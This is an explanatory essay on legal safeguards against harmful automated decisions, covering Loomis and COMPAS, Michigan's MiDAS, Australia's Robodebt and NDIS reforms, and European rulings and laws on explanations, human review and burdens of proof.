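Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge saw a report from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. It rated Loomis high-risk. The judge mentioned the score and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the company would not reveal how it weighed the factors behind the score.

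In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It noted that Loomis could check the inputs to his score, which were public records and his own answers. The judge had also considered other evidence and said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. The court held that a score may inform a sentence but must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

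It also required any report containing a COMPAS score to warn the sentencing judge in writing that the company keeps its method secret, that scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies suggest the tool rates minority offenders as higher-risk too often. The report must also disclose if nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

Loomis could contest a wrong entry about his past, but he could not show that the model gave a correct entry too much weight. The plaintiffs in Idaho and Arkansas found this kind of error once they had access to the formula. The warnings do not make such an error easier to find. They are meant to make a judge distrust the score, but they give no information for deciding how much. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS had been a serious problem in the case.

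The outcome differs from the others because a sentencing judge has to hear the defendant and explain the sentence, whereas in Idaho and Arkansas the formula set the budget or the hours and nobody had discretion to change the result. How much weight that difference deserves depends on whether judges set the score aside when other evidence contradicts it. It is hard for a defendant to disprove a judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without the score.

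| Case | What the person could not check | What happened | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *K.W. v. Armstrong*, Idaho | The formula and the data behind it | The court ordered testing, better explanations and help with challenges | Summary judgment, then settlement |
| *Ledgerwood*, Arkansas | How the software turned answers into hours | The court barred the algorithm because the public had no proper notice of it | Permanent injunction |
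| Houston teachers | The calculation of the score | The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify | Ruling before trial, then settlement |
| *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin | How the tool weighed each factor | The court allowed the score, with warnings and limits | Appeal against a sentence |

### How the remedies would have worked on MiDAS

Advance notice and individual reasons would have helped people such as Bauserman, who read their letters and had an answer. If a notice had listed the disputed weeks and the wages the agency believed it had found, the woman in the income-spreading example could have replied that she earned nothing in those weeks. Such a notice would not have helped Mendyk, who never saw a letter, unless the agency had also stopped treating silence as fraud.

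For a standard to be checkable, a person needs to know what she must show to win, such as that a misstatement was a mistake, and she or her expert needs to be able to repeat the calculation. The Houston settlement dealt with repeating the calculation. Knowing what to show mattered more for MiDAS, because the arithmetic was easy to repeat but no answer was certain to count as proof of good faith.

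Testing also helps people who never respond, and it could have required only a small sample. If 85% of automatic fraud findings would fail a proper review, reviewing 20 chosen at random would uncover 17 bad ones on average. If the error rate were a tenth as high, a sample of 20 would still contain at least one error about 83% of the time. However, the test must compare the findings with evidence from outside the system. Michigan would have found no errors if it had checked its findings against the same logic trees that produced them.

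Public rule-making would have required the agency to announce that it planned to treat an unanswered questionnaire as intentional fraud and to average wages over a quarter. Lawyers and unions could have objected before the first letter went out. Stephen Geskey, a senior agency official, testified that he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that nobody acted on his advice, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recorded in 2021.

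### Which current rules adopt them

No general American statute requires all these safeguards, and each set of rules covers different institutions. Unemployment agencies face the most direct restriction. In September 2015 the Department of Labor told Michigan that a fraud finding requires a complete investigation and a chance to rebut the allegations, and that an automated system may not make the finding. The director of Michigan's unemployment agency replied that the agency's staff had found no such limit in the regulations, but the department formally found a violation that November.

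In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum safeguards or stop using the system. They must test it before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and keep humans accountable for it. Where appropriate, they must also give people timely human review and a chance to appeal.

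The memorandum covers testing in more detail than the other remedies. It replaced a 2024 version and dropped that version's requirement that agencies notify people whom AI had negatively affected. A person may therefore be able to appeal a decision without learning that AI contributed to it, although constitutional due process and the 1988 law on data matching still apply where they did before. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the safeguards in particular cases. The memorandum does not bind states, so it would not have covered MiDAS.

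California's privacy agency has issued regulations for private businesses above certain size thresholds that use automated technology for significant decisions, including those about lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. These businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. They must tell people in advance that they use the technology and what for, and explain to anyone who asks how the system reached a result about them. They must also generally let people opt out, unless they offer an appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision.

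The regulations cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which resembles the "solely automated" limit in European law. But California defines human involvement more strictly. The person must know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An official who approved every MiDAS finding by clicking a button would not have met this definition.

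Businesses do not have to reveal trade secrets in their explanations, so an applicant could face the same obstacle as the Houston teachers. Only people who ask for an explanation can get one. Neither the California regulations nor the federal memorandum states who must prove a disputed fact when someone appeals.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, the first broad state law on high-risk AI, would have required companies to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement without that duty on 14 May 2026, before the original took effect, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) describes the new law as focused on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review.

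Colorado's new law applies when automated tools "materially influence" a consequential decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). This trigger is broader than California's because it can cover tools that influence a decision a human still makes. A score used the way COMPAS was used in Loomis's sentencing could meet such a test if the law covered sentencing.

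Companies must make disclosures when such a decision has an adverse outcome. According to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), an outcome is adverse if it materially reduces someone's access to an opportunity or service, or gives them materially worse terms, such as a higher price or lower pay. A company may therefore have to make these disclosures even when it approves a loan, if the interest rate is unusually high.

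The new law replaces a duty to prevent harm with duties to inform people and let them object. Discrimination is hard to see in a single case, as the Dutch parents found, so the change leaves more of the work of detecting it to the people least able to do so. Companies had complained that the original law was too broad and costly, and the federal government was preparing to challenge state AI laws in court. Skadden considers that pressure a likely reason for the change.

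The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 if Colorado's attorney general finishes the necessary rules by then. Davis Wright Tremaine says a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it.

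## Australia's Robodebt scheme and the reforms that followed, 2015 to 2026

Australia's Robodebt scheme used the same arithmetic as Michigan's income spreading, but over longer periods and nationwide. Between 2015 and 2019, Centrelink, the federal welfare payment service, compared the earnings people reported to it with the annual incomes employers reported to the tax office. Where the two seemed not to match, it demanded repayment. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. Carney is a law professor who ruled against the scheme in 2017 as a tribunal member.

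Before Robodebt, staff had long matched the two sets of records and investigated the differences, which produced about 20,000 debts a year. Robodebt removed the investigation and produced 20,000 debts a week.

### How averaging created debts

Australian unemployment benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and earns nothing for the next 13 while she draws benefits. She reports all of this correctly. Her employer tells the tax office that she earned A$26,000 that year, and Centrelink's system divides the total by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. If benefits fall by half of any income above A$100, the system calculates that each payment was A$450 too high, which adds up to a debt of A$5,850 over 13 fortnights, although she owes nothing.

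The annual total cannot show whether she owes anything. A man who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it while claiming benefits for 13 fortnights really would owe A$5,850, and his tax record would look the same as hers. Averaging could also miss real overpayments. If someone on benefits all year hid A$2,600 earned in a single fortnight, the average would be A$100 a fortnight and the system would find no debt.

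The method is reliable only for people with steady earnings. Carney notes that data the government already held showed it could not assume welfare recipients had steady earnings.

### Missing payslips and unanswered letters

In its letters, Centrelink asked people to go online and confirm or correct their income, but did not explain that the system would average it. Many people saw a correct annual total and confirmed it, without realising that this would create a debt.

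To prevent averaging, a person had to enter her earnings for each fortnight and be able to support them with payslips or bank statements. Centrelink could ask about work as far back as 2010, although it had earlier told people to keep their payslips for only six months. Some employers had since closed, and others did not answer former staff. Centrelink could legally demand the records from employers, and its staff had routinely done so before Robodebt. Under the approach in *Kerr*, its failure to demand them would have counted against it.

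If a person did not reply, or replied without enough detail, the system used the average. Some people never replied because the letter went to an old address. Centrelink could then deduct the debt from a person's current benefits, take their tax refunds or send private debt collectors after them. For part of the time the scheme ran, it also added a 10% penalty for not supplying the information.

### Three legal faults

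Carney identifies three legal faults in the scheme. Centrelink had no power to use an average as proof of what someone earned in a particular fortnight, because the law based benefits on actual fortnightly income. It also reversed the burden of proof by leaving people to show that they owed nothing. Finally, it failed to meet the standard of proof, because an average alone was no evidence of a debt, and a decision based on it was therefore legally irrational.

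These three faults would have needed different remedies, although a wage record from the employer would have dealt with all of them. Parliament could have fixed the first by making average income the legal measure of entitlement, but people would still have lost money for fortnights in which they earned nothing. Putting the burden of proof back on Centrelink would have achieved little if officials had continued to accept averages as sufficient evidence. The standard of proof mattered most for people who never replied, because their silence did not make the average better evidence.

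### Why review did not stop it

People who appealed often won. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could decide welfare cases afresh on facts and law, ruled against the scheme in about 210 first-level decisions, and the government appealed none of them. First-level hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish its reasons, whereas an appeal would have led to a public hearing and ruling. The Royal Commission that later investigated Robodebt found that officials had deliberately avoided appeals because a higher-level ruling could have forced them to abandon income averaging for everyone. Centrelink dropped the debts of people who won and kept using averaging on others.

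Most people never reached the tribunal. The department first sent them back to the official who had made the original decision, a step that no law required. They then had to go through a second internal review, by a specialist review officer. Carney adds that the department delayed or refused to make the formal decision that would have let people appeal outside the department.

Carney calculated that about one debt in 2,000, or roughly 400 in all, reached external review. Centrelink had not labelled Robodebt cases, so to count them departmental staff had to search tribunal files by hand for suspiciously steady fortnightly earnings. Nobody knows how many people gave up after losing an internal review.

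The low rate of appeals also made the scheme look accurate. Robodebt's error rate would be about 0.03%, or 210 losses out of 794,000 debts, if it were calculated in the same way as the 3.3% reversal rate in *Mathews*.

Other watchdogs did not make up for this. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had strong powers but left doubts about the scheme's legality out of published reports. Parliamentary committees lacked the staff and expert advice to find the legal flaw. The details of the method stayed secret, and Carney writes that even the lawyers who took Robodebt to the Federal Court did not know exactly how it worked.

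### The court orders and the settlements

Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, supported two challenges in the Federal Court. In the first, the government recalculated Madeleine Masterton's debt as zero before the court could rule, leaving it nothing to decide. Deanna Amato brought the second after the government took her tax refund to pay a debt calculated by averaging her income.

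On 27 November 2019 Justice Davies declared Amato's debt invalid with the government's consent, so there was no trial. The orders recorded that the evidence could not have satisfied a decision maker that she owed the money, and that there was no proper basis for the penalty or for taking her refund. The orders formally covered only Amato, but the government had already announced that it would stop raising debts on averages alone. In 2020 it agreed to refund people who had paid such debts, generally without asking them to apply.

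The class action *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* covered everyone else affected. Justice Murphy approved the first settlement in 2021 and called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration". The settlement added A$112 million in compensation to the A$1.751 billion in refunds and cancelled debts.

The claimants later appealed, arguing that the compensation was inadequate given what the Royal Commission had uncovered about officials' conduct. The government settled the appeal in September 2025, and Justice Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. The settlement added A$475 million in compensation, or A$548.5 million with legal and administrative costs. Carney puts the total cost of refunds, cancelled debts and settlements at A$2.4 billion. Divided evenly among 526,000 people, the first compensation payment would be about A$210 each and the second about A$900.

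Robodebt's sponsors had hoped to save A$4 billion or more. The scheme instead cost the government heavily, but only because lawyers found a legal flaw and the government also repaid people who had not appealed. If it had repaid only the people who won at the tribunal, the scheme would have been very profitable.

### What the Royal Commission recommended

Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the Royal Commission and reported in July 2023. She called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would be unlawful without new legislation, but the proposal went to ministers without that warning. The commission heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

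Two of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations specifically concern automation. Recommendation 17.1 asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated public services. It also called for people affected by automated decisions to have a clear path to review, for agency websites to explain in plain language that automation is used and how the process works, and for independent experts to be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. Recommendation 17.2 asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated systems, including for fairness, bias and ease of use.

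Publishing the rules would probably have exposed Robodebt quickly, since anyone who saw the instruction to divide annual income by 26 could have produced a counterexample. An auditor could have helped people who never replied. Neither recommendation covers who must prove a debt, so an agency could follow both while stating on its website that people must disprove the debts it claims they owe.

The government accepted the two recommendations but has not yet carried them out. It rejected another proposal, to end the automatic exemption of cabinet documents from freedom of information requests.

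### The new tribunal's powers

The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024. Its president must tell ministers, agencies and an advisory body called the Administrative Review Council about systemic problems that emerge from its cases. After such a referral, the agency has three months to report its response to the council, and both the tribunal and the council must cover referrals in their annual reports. The president can also send important cases to a senior panel, whose rulings other tribunal members must take into account.

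The tribunal can publish anonymised reasons but rarely does. By the end of July 2025 it had published 104 social security decisions, about 2% of those it had finalised. Second-level social security hearings, which used to be public, are now private.

These powers address the way officials kept the 210 losses from affecting the wider scheme. The old tribunal found the problem early but had no means of making the government act on it. Robodebt's low appeal rate is therefore a weaker objection to the new system than it appears. At 20,000 debts a week, an appeal rate of one in 2,000 still produces ten cases a week, which is enough to reveal a pattern if someone is looking for it.

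The first real test had a mixed result. Services Australia, the agency that now runs Centrelink, had for years wrongly divided people's earnings when their pay period overlapped two benefit fortnights, causing at least 100,000 incorrect payments. After a panel of the old tribunal ruled on the problem in 2024, officials paused recovery of the affected debts, and the new tribunal's president referred the problem to the council, the first systemic referral. The council declined to hold an inquiry. Parliament later changed the law retrospectively and created a compensation scheme, which Carney calls arbitrary.

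In 2026 the High Court held that if an official knows when someone received income but cannot establish when they earned it, the income counts in the fortnight it was received. This is also a default rule, but it relies on a known date rather than assumed earnings in other fortnights.

The tribunal missed another fault. In April 2022 a change in the law gave officials discretion over whether to cancel the benefits of jobseekers who had not met certain requirements, but the automated system kept cancelling them as if cancellation were mandatory. The Ombudsman criticised the employment department for taking ten months to pause the cancellations after recognising the problem. In December 2025 the department promised that public servants would always be involved in these decisions.

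### A flawed scheme that is lawful

The Federal Court stopped Robodebt because it was illegal. Carney therefore imagines a future scheme with all of Robodebt's faults except the illegality, and another that uses a sophisticated machine-learning or language model. He asks whether people would discover the flaw, whether they could get their own decisions reviewed, whether one person's success would help others, and whether the government would fix the system.

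People might not discover how an automated system made a decision about them. Privacy rules that take effect on 10 December 2026 may require an agency to disclose that it uses automation, but not how the system works. If the important details were in cabinet documents, the government could still keep them secret. People could request other documents under freedom of information law, but only if they already suspected that a computer was involved.

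A person who did learn of the flaw could appeal more effectively than before. If she won, the tribunal could refer the problem to the government, but it could not order the agency to correct everyone else's decision. The three-month deadline for reporting back is also long for an automated system. At Robodebt's peak rate, an agency that did not pause its system would issue about 260,000 more debts in that time.

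Carney concludes that the reforms protect individuals better but do too little about systemic harm. He wants a regulator with enforcement powers that looks for problems without waiting for complaints, and he would require agencies to publish their welfare algorithms in full. In its 2024 consultation, the government instead asked how to balance transparency against protecting sensitive information about its systems. That concern is reasonable for fraud detection, where publishing the warning signs could help people evade detection, but secrecy is much harder to justify for a formula that calculates how much someone owes.

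Carney also rejects rules that give less protection to decisions that seem low-risk. The errors in dividing earnings were often small in any one fortnight, so a regulator might have put them in the lowest risk category, but they affected huge numbers of people and added up over years.

Letting tribunals or regulators stop a lawful scheme raises a democratic objection. If Parliament has openly voted to average people's incomes, voters can hold its members responsible, and a tribunal has to apply the law. Having to legislate for Robodebt would at least have made the government defend the averaging rule in public, which its officials had avoided. The objection is weaker when Parliament passes a broad power to automate and leaves the formula for later. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026) reports that by 2024 Australian statutes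 contained 46 provisions allowing computers to make official decisions, and that many of these had no safeguards.

### Automating disability decisions

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. It had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). Its costs rose by 22% in 2022–23, and in May 2026 the government introduced a bill to slow their growth and allow the agency that runs the scheme to automate decisions.

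The original version went beyond arithmetic and let computer programs exercise discretion and make "evaluative" judgments, which Brennan and colleagues believed no Australian law had expressly allowed before. They give the example of a benefit for citizens. If everyone on a citizenship database qualifies, a computer can check the list at least as accurately as a person can, but if only citizens at risk of poverty qualify, someone has to judge that risk from the details of a person's life.

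The bill also let the minister extend automation to any other decision under the scheme. Only the agency's chief executive could replace a wrong automated result. The chief executive could not delegate this power and did not have to consider requests for correction. If 1% of participants made such a request each year, the chief executive would receive about 30 every working day.

In an article for their university (UTS, 2026), Santow and Sacher added that the bill exempted automated decisions from the normal internal review by a more senior officer. They accepted that computers are often better at routine calculations and objected mainly to automating judgments about what support a person needs.

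The government argued that automation would make services faster and more consistent. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), the agency would use automation for tasks such as processing claims and payments. After criticism, the government agreed that the agency must publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. An independent reviewer will also examine the changes in 2029.

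Parliament passed the amended bill on 19 August (NDIS Commission, *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026*, 2026). The Act is now in force, and its automation powers began on 27 August. *What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next* (2026), a guide by the advocacy group People with Disability Australia, sets out the government's account of the final law. By that account, humans must decide matters that require judgment, computers may apply only clear and objective rules under human oversight, and participants keep their review rights.

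If the law works as the government describes, it answers the main objection to the original bill. But limiting automation to clear, objective rules would not alone have prevented Robodebt, because dividing an annual income by 26 requires no judgment and can still be the wrong rule. Seven days' notice might let an expert spot such an error, but it leaves little time to get the agency to fix it.

### Debts and silence under the new disability law

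Other parts of the law address Robodebt's failures more directly. While the bill was before Parliament, National Legal Aid, which represents Australia's legal aid commissions, told senators that people had no right to a review if the NDIS agency wrongly raised a debt, according to abilityNEWS's *Lawyers demand the right to challenge NDIS automations*.

*Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026) describes several safeguards that the government then added. The agency must tell participants that a debt exists and why, and give them 28 days to respond. It must then say whether it will recover the money and explain how it reached that decision. Participants must keep payment records for three years, but those without a record in the required format can offer other evidence that they received the service.

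These rules would have helped people who had lost their payslips, and they require the agency to give reasons before it collects a debt. But the department's list of debt safeguards does not include an appeal to an independent tribunal or a rule on who loses if neither side can prove what happened.

The law gives people who do not respond more protection than Robodebt did. The agency can suspend a participant's plan if she does not respond, but only after at least five attempts to reach her through her preferred means of contact. The first and last attempts must be three to four months apart. Attempts made while she is in hospital or homeless do not count.

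If the agency does not decide a request for a new assessment within 90 days, the law now treats the request as refused, so the participant can seek a review. Robodebt officials had kept people out of the tribunal by not making a formal decision, and this rule prevents the same tactic for reassessments.

A larger dispute concerns how the agency will set people's budgets. From April 2027, trained assessors will interview participants, and the results will help determine their funding. Brennan and colleagues, drawing on press reports, write that staff will not be able to change the budget that the assessment tool, I-CAN version 6, produces. An assessor who thinks a budget is wrong can only ask for a new assessment with different inputs.

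An agency spokesperson said this was not an automated system because trained people would conduct the assessments. Brennan and colleagues reply that human involvement makes a process less automated only if the human has real power over the outcome. Their argument is stronger when the tool's formula is at fault, because an assessor who re-enters accurate answers will get the same wrong budget. The government says participants will receive a report explaining how their budget was decided, which should help them identify wrong inputs. PWDA notes that important details of the process are still undecided.

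### The aged-care tool

Australia already uses a system of this kind to assess older people for care at home. An assessor enters information about the person, and the Integrated Assessment Tool determines their level of funding. Until recently, the assessor had to accept the result. In Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026), the independent MP Kate Chaney says that decision makers could not override results they believed were wrong, and that some people lost support even as their condition worsened.

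Brennan and colleagues report that by March 2026 people had made 834 requests for review, and that demand for help from advocates had risen by 50% since the tool's introduction. The Ombudsman opened an investigation. The number of requests does not give an error rate, because some may have been unfounded and many people with wrong results may not have asked for a review. A fixed formula has the advantage of giving people with the same recorded needs the same funding, whichever assessor they see, but it cannot take account of a need that the questions do not cover.

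The government has since agreed to a change under pressure from the Senate. According to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), the change applies only to results that are "clearly incorrect". This could set a high standard of proof. If an assessor thinks a person probably needs more care but cannot call the tool's result clearly incorrect, that result would stand. A lower threshold would protect more people from underfunding, but would probably make assessors' decisions less consistent.

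### The unfinished national framework

The government began work on recommendation 17.1 in November 2024, when the Attorney-General's Department published a consultation paper that received more than 40 submissions. Carney criticises the paper for neglecting the question of who would monitor agencies and enforce the rules. Nothing followed until July 2026, when ministers promised a framework to regulate automated decisions across federal agencies.

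On 7 September Kate Chaney MP introduced her own bill, the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026. It would require agencies to tell people when they had used automation, allow humans to override high-risk decisions and provide a fast review. The Ombudsman would oversee a public register of automated systems. Her *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) cites findings that at least 23 agencies used automated decision-making but only four disclosed it on their websites.

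The bill would help people who don't know that a computer was involved in a decision, and its single set of rules would avoid a separate dispute over each new system. But as its supporters describe it, the main remedies still depend on a person asking for a review and do not require an agency to prove a debt before collecting it.

The government was unlikely to support Chaney's bill because it was developing its own safeguards, and the bill cannot pass the House of Representatives without the support of the government, which has a majority there. A spokesperson for Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said that consultations were continuing so that the framework would be "appropriate, effective, and durable". Continued consultation makes some sense, since a single rule for disability budgets, visas and tax refunds could easily be too strict for one and too weak for another. But agencies are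 already automating decisions before the framework is in place.

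## European and Canadian rules on reasons, human review and reversed burdens, 2017 to 2026

European law already contains much of what Australia is still drafting. Since 2017, courts in the Netherlands and Italy have required public authorities to explain the software behind their decisions, and EU law gives people a right to human review of many automated decisions. These rules help a person find out why a decision went against her, but few of them settle who loses when nobody can prove whether the decision was right. European law puts the burden of proof on the organisation in some disputes, chiefly those about discrimination and defective products, but rarely in disputes about a debt or a stopped payment.

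### Courts that made the state explain its software

Nitrogen from farms and traffic damages protected habitats. In 2015 the Dutch government began allocating the nitrogen pollution still allowed near nature reserves, using software called AERIUS to calculate how much a new project would add. Environmental groups challenged permits for livestock farms at the Council of State, but they could not check the calculations without knowing what they were based on.

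In May 2017 the Council ruled that partly automated decisions can become a "black box", which puts people who challenge them at a disadvantage against the authority. It ordered the responsible ministers to disclose the choices, data and assumptions behind the programme and its software. The disclosure had to be complete, timely and unprompted, so that people could challenge the permits and judges could review them. Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, complained that legal journals had discussed the nitrogen rulings at length but overlooked this part.

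The duty to disclose without waiting for a request helps people who do not know what to ask for, but it has limits. According to De Bellis in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, an authority need not release its entire dataset if it explains its choices about the data it used for the decision. The ruling also left the challengers to find the errors themselves. Nor does disclosure make a harsh rule less harsh, since the same court kept accepting full repayment of childcare benefits until 2019.

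The Italian cases came from a 2015 school reform, when the education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts across the country. It sent some teachers to provinces far from home, while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts those teachers had wanted. Italian law did not define an automated administrative decision, and still does not (Galetta and D'Ancona, *Italy*, 2026), so the judges had to work from general principles.

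In April 2019 Italy's Council of State, its highest administrative court, held that the teachers were entitled to know who had written the algorithm, how it had been developed, which priorities it applied and which data it used. The ministry also had to explain the formula so that people and judges could relate it to the legal rule behind it. In December the court added that a human must be able to check the result and confirm or reject it, and that the algorithm must not discriminate.

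The December rulings also found the procedure invalid because it was impossible to understand how the software had assigned the posts. A teacher therefore did not have to show which step had gone wrong. This comes close to reversing the burden of proof, because the ministry lost by failing to explain the assignments.

The third case concerned SyRI, the Dutch system that linked government records on matters such as work, taxes, housing and debts to find people who might be committing fraud. The state refused to reveal the risk model or its indicators because, it argued, people would adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled without seeing them and did not order the state to disclose them.

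But the court then could not check the state's description of what the system did. The Dutch answer in Zußner's *Case 6* (2026) explains that this affected the court's assessment of whether the intrusion into private life struck the fair balance that the European Convention on Human Rights requires. The court found that the intrusion did not strike that balance and declared the legislation invalid. The judge in the Houston teachers' case had similarly reasoned that a government may keep its method secret but may then lose the right to use it.

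In the Netherlands, administrative courts hear challenges to individual decisions, while civil courts hear challenges to the use of an algorithm as such (Verboeket and van den Brink, 2026, *Netherlands*). A parent appealing against a childcare debt in an administrative court therefore had to go to a civil court for a ruling on the risk model.

### What Article 22 covers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since May 2018, to companies as well as public bodies. Its Article 22 restricts an automated decision if three conditions are met:

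- There is a decision about a person. The EU's Court of Justice reads this broadly.
- The decision rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.
- The decision has legal effects, such as the loss of a benefit, or affects the person in a similarly significant way, such as an automatic refusal of credit.

An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 leaves legislators to choose them. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data,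 such as information about health or ethnic origin.

Michigan's automatic fraud findings would have met all three conditions. The Dutch risk model probably would not have, because officials made the decisions and the rule, like the 1995 directive, covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

Courts can examine claims that a human was involved in a decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whom Uber had removed from its app over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement was little more than symbolic.

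Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to contest a decision but does not specify who must prove that it was wrong. Other parts of the regulation help somewhat, because an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies with them, including the duty to keep personal data accurate. Someone who disputes the accuracy of their data can also demand that the organisation restrict its use of the data while it checks. A person whose file shows wages she never earned could use this right to put a debt on hold, although EU countries may limit the right for purposes such as tax and social security.

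### Credit scores and trade secrets

Many automated decisions involve two organisations, one that calculates a score and another that acts on it. In Germany, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it outlined the method but would not disclose how much weight it gave each factor. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

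The Court of Justice rejected this in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. If only the lender's refusal counted, the applicant could have demanded an explanation from the lender, which did not know how the score worked, but not from the company that calculated it.

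The ruling makes it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by splitting up a decision. It could also apply to a fraud score that one company sells and another uses to close accounts. It is uncertain how heavily the second company must rely on the score for the ruling to apply, and a person whose account is closed may need that company's internal records to show that its staff almost never depart from the score.

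In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because, according to an automated credit check, she could not afford it. The Court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this requirement, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough.

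The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result. Freiesleben and colleagues proved that such a counterfactual explanation is not enough to overturn a decision. An applicant may learn that a different address would have earned her a better score, but not whether the agency had good grounds for giving addresses so much weight.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that the information was a trade secret. The court held that a company making this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides what the person may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. An independent body can therefore examine the evidence even if the person never does, whereas the Wisconsin court in *Loomis* left the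 formula secret. But a judge who receives the formula may not know what to look for without the person's own expert.

### The fine on Uber

The largest penalty for breaking Article 22 began with complaints by 171 Uber drivers in France. The French human rights league passed them to the French regulator, and the Dutch data protection authority took over the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in 2026, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

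The authority found that Uber had suspended drivers automatically when it suspected fraud or their customer ratings were too low. Persistent low ratings led to permanent deactivation. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while suspended, and the company had not told them enough about the automated decisions. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has since stopped the violations.

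Uber has appealed the €825m fine, the second-largest so far under the GDPR, and no court has given a final ruling. The company called the fine disproportionate and said that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest a suspension (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*).

The authority did not have to decide whether any particular driver had cheated, because the violation was in how Uber made the decisions. This allows enforcement where individual proof would be difficult, but a driver cannot use the finding to show that the accusation against him was false. The fine is about €4.8 million for each driver who complained, but none of it goes to the drivers, who would have to bring separate claims for lost earnings.

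### The right to an explanation under the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system, even if a human makes the final choice and the decision is therefore not "solely automated". A person affected by the decision can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

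An annex to the Act lists the high-risk systems covered by this right, including those for selecting job applicants, scoring creditworthiness and assessing eligibility for public benefits. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already gives the same right, or where the law makes an exception. It provides a right to an explanation but no right to have the decision changed, and it has no rule on the burden of proof.

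Lawyers disagree about whether Article 86 of the EU AI Act would help people whom an algorithm flags for benefit fraud. The EU answer in Zußner's comparison concludes that it would not, because the Act excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, and De Bellis agrees. But that exclusion appears only in the annex's entry on credit scoring. A separate entry, without the exclusion, covers systems that authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. The comparison's Dutch contributors think the fraud-flagging system could be high-risk.

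The EU answer also relies on an exception for systems that only do preparatory work. That exception does not apply if the system profiles people, and a tool that estimates who may be committing fraud usually does. On the better reading, a fraud tool used to reclaim benefits can therefore fall under Article 86, but no court has settled the question.

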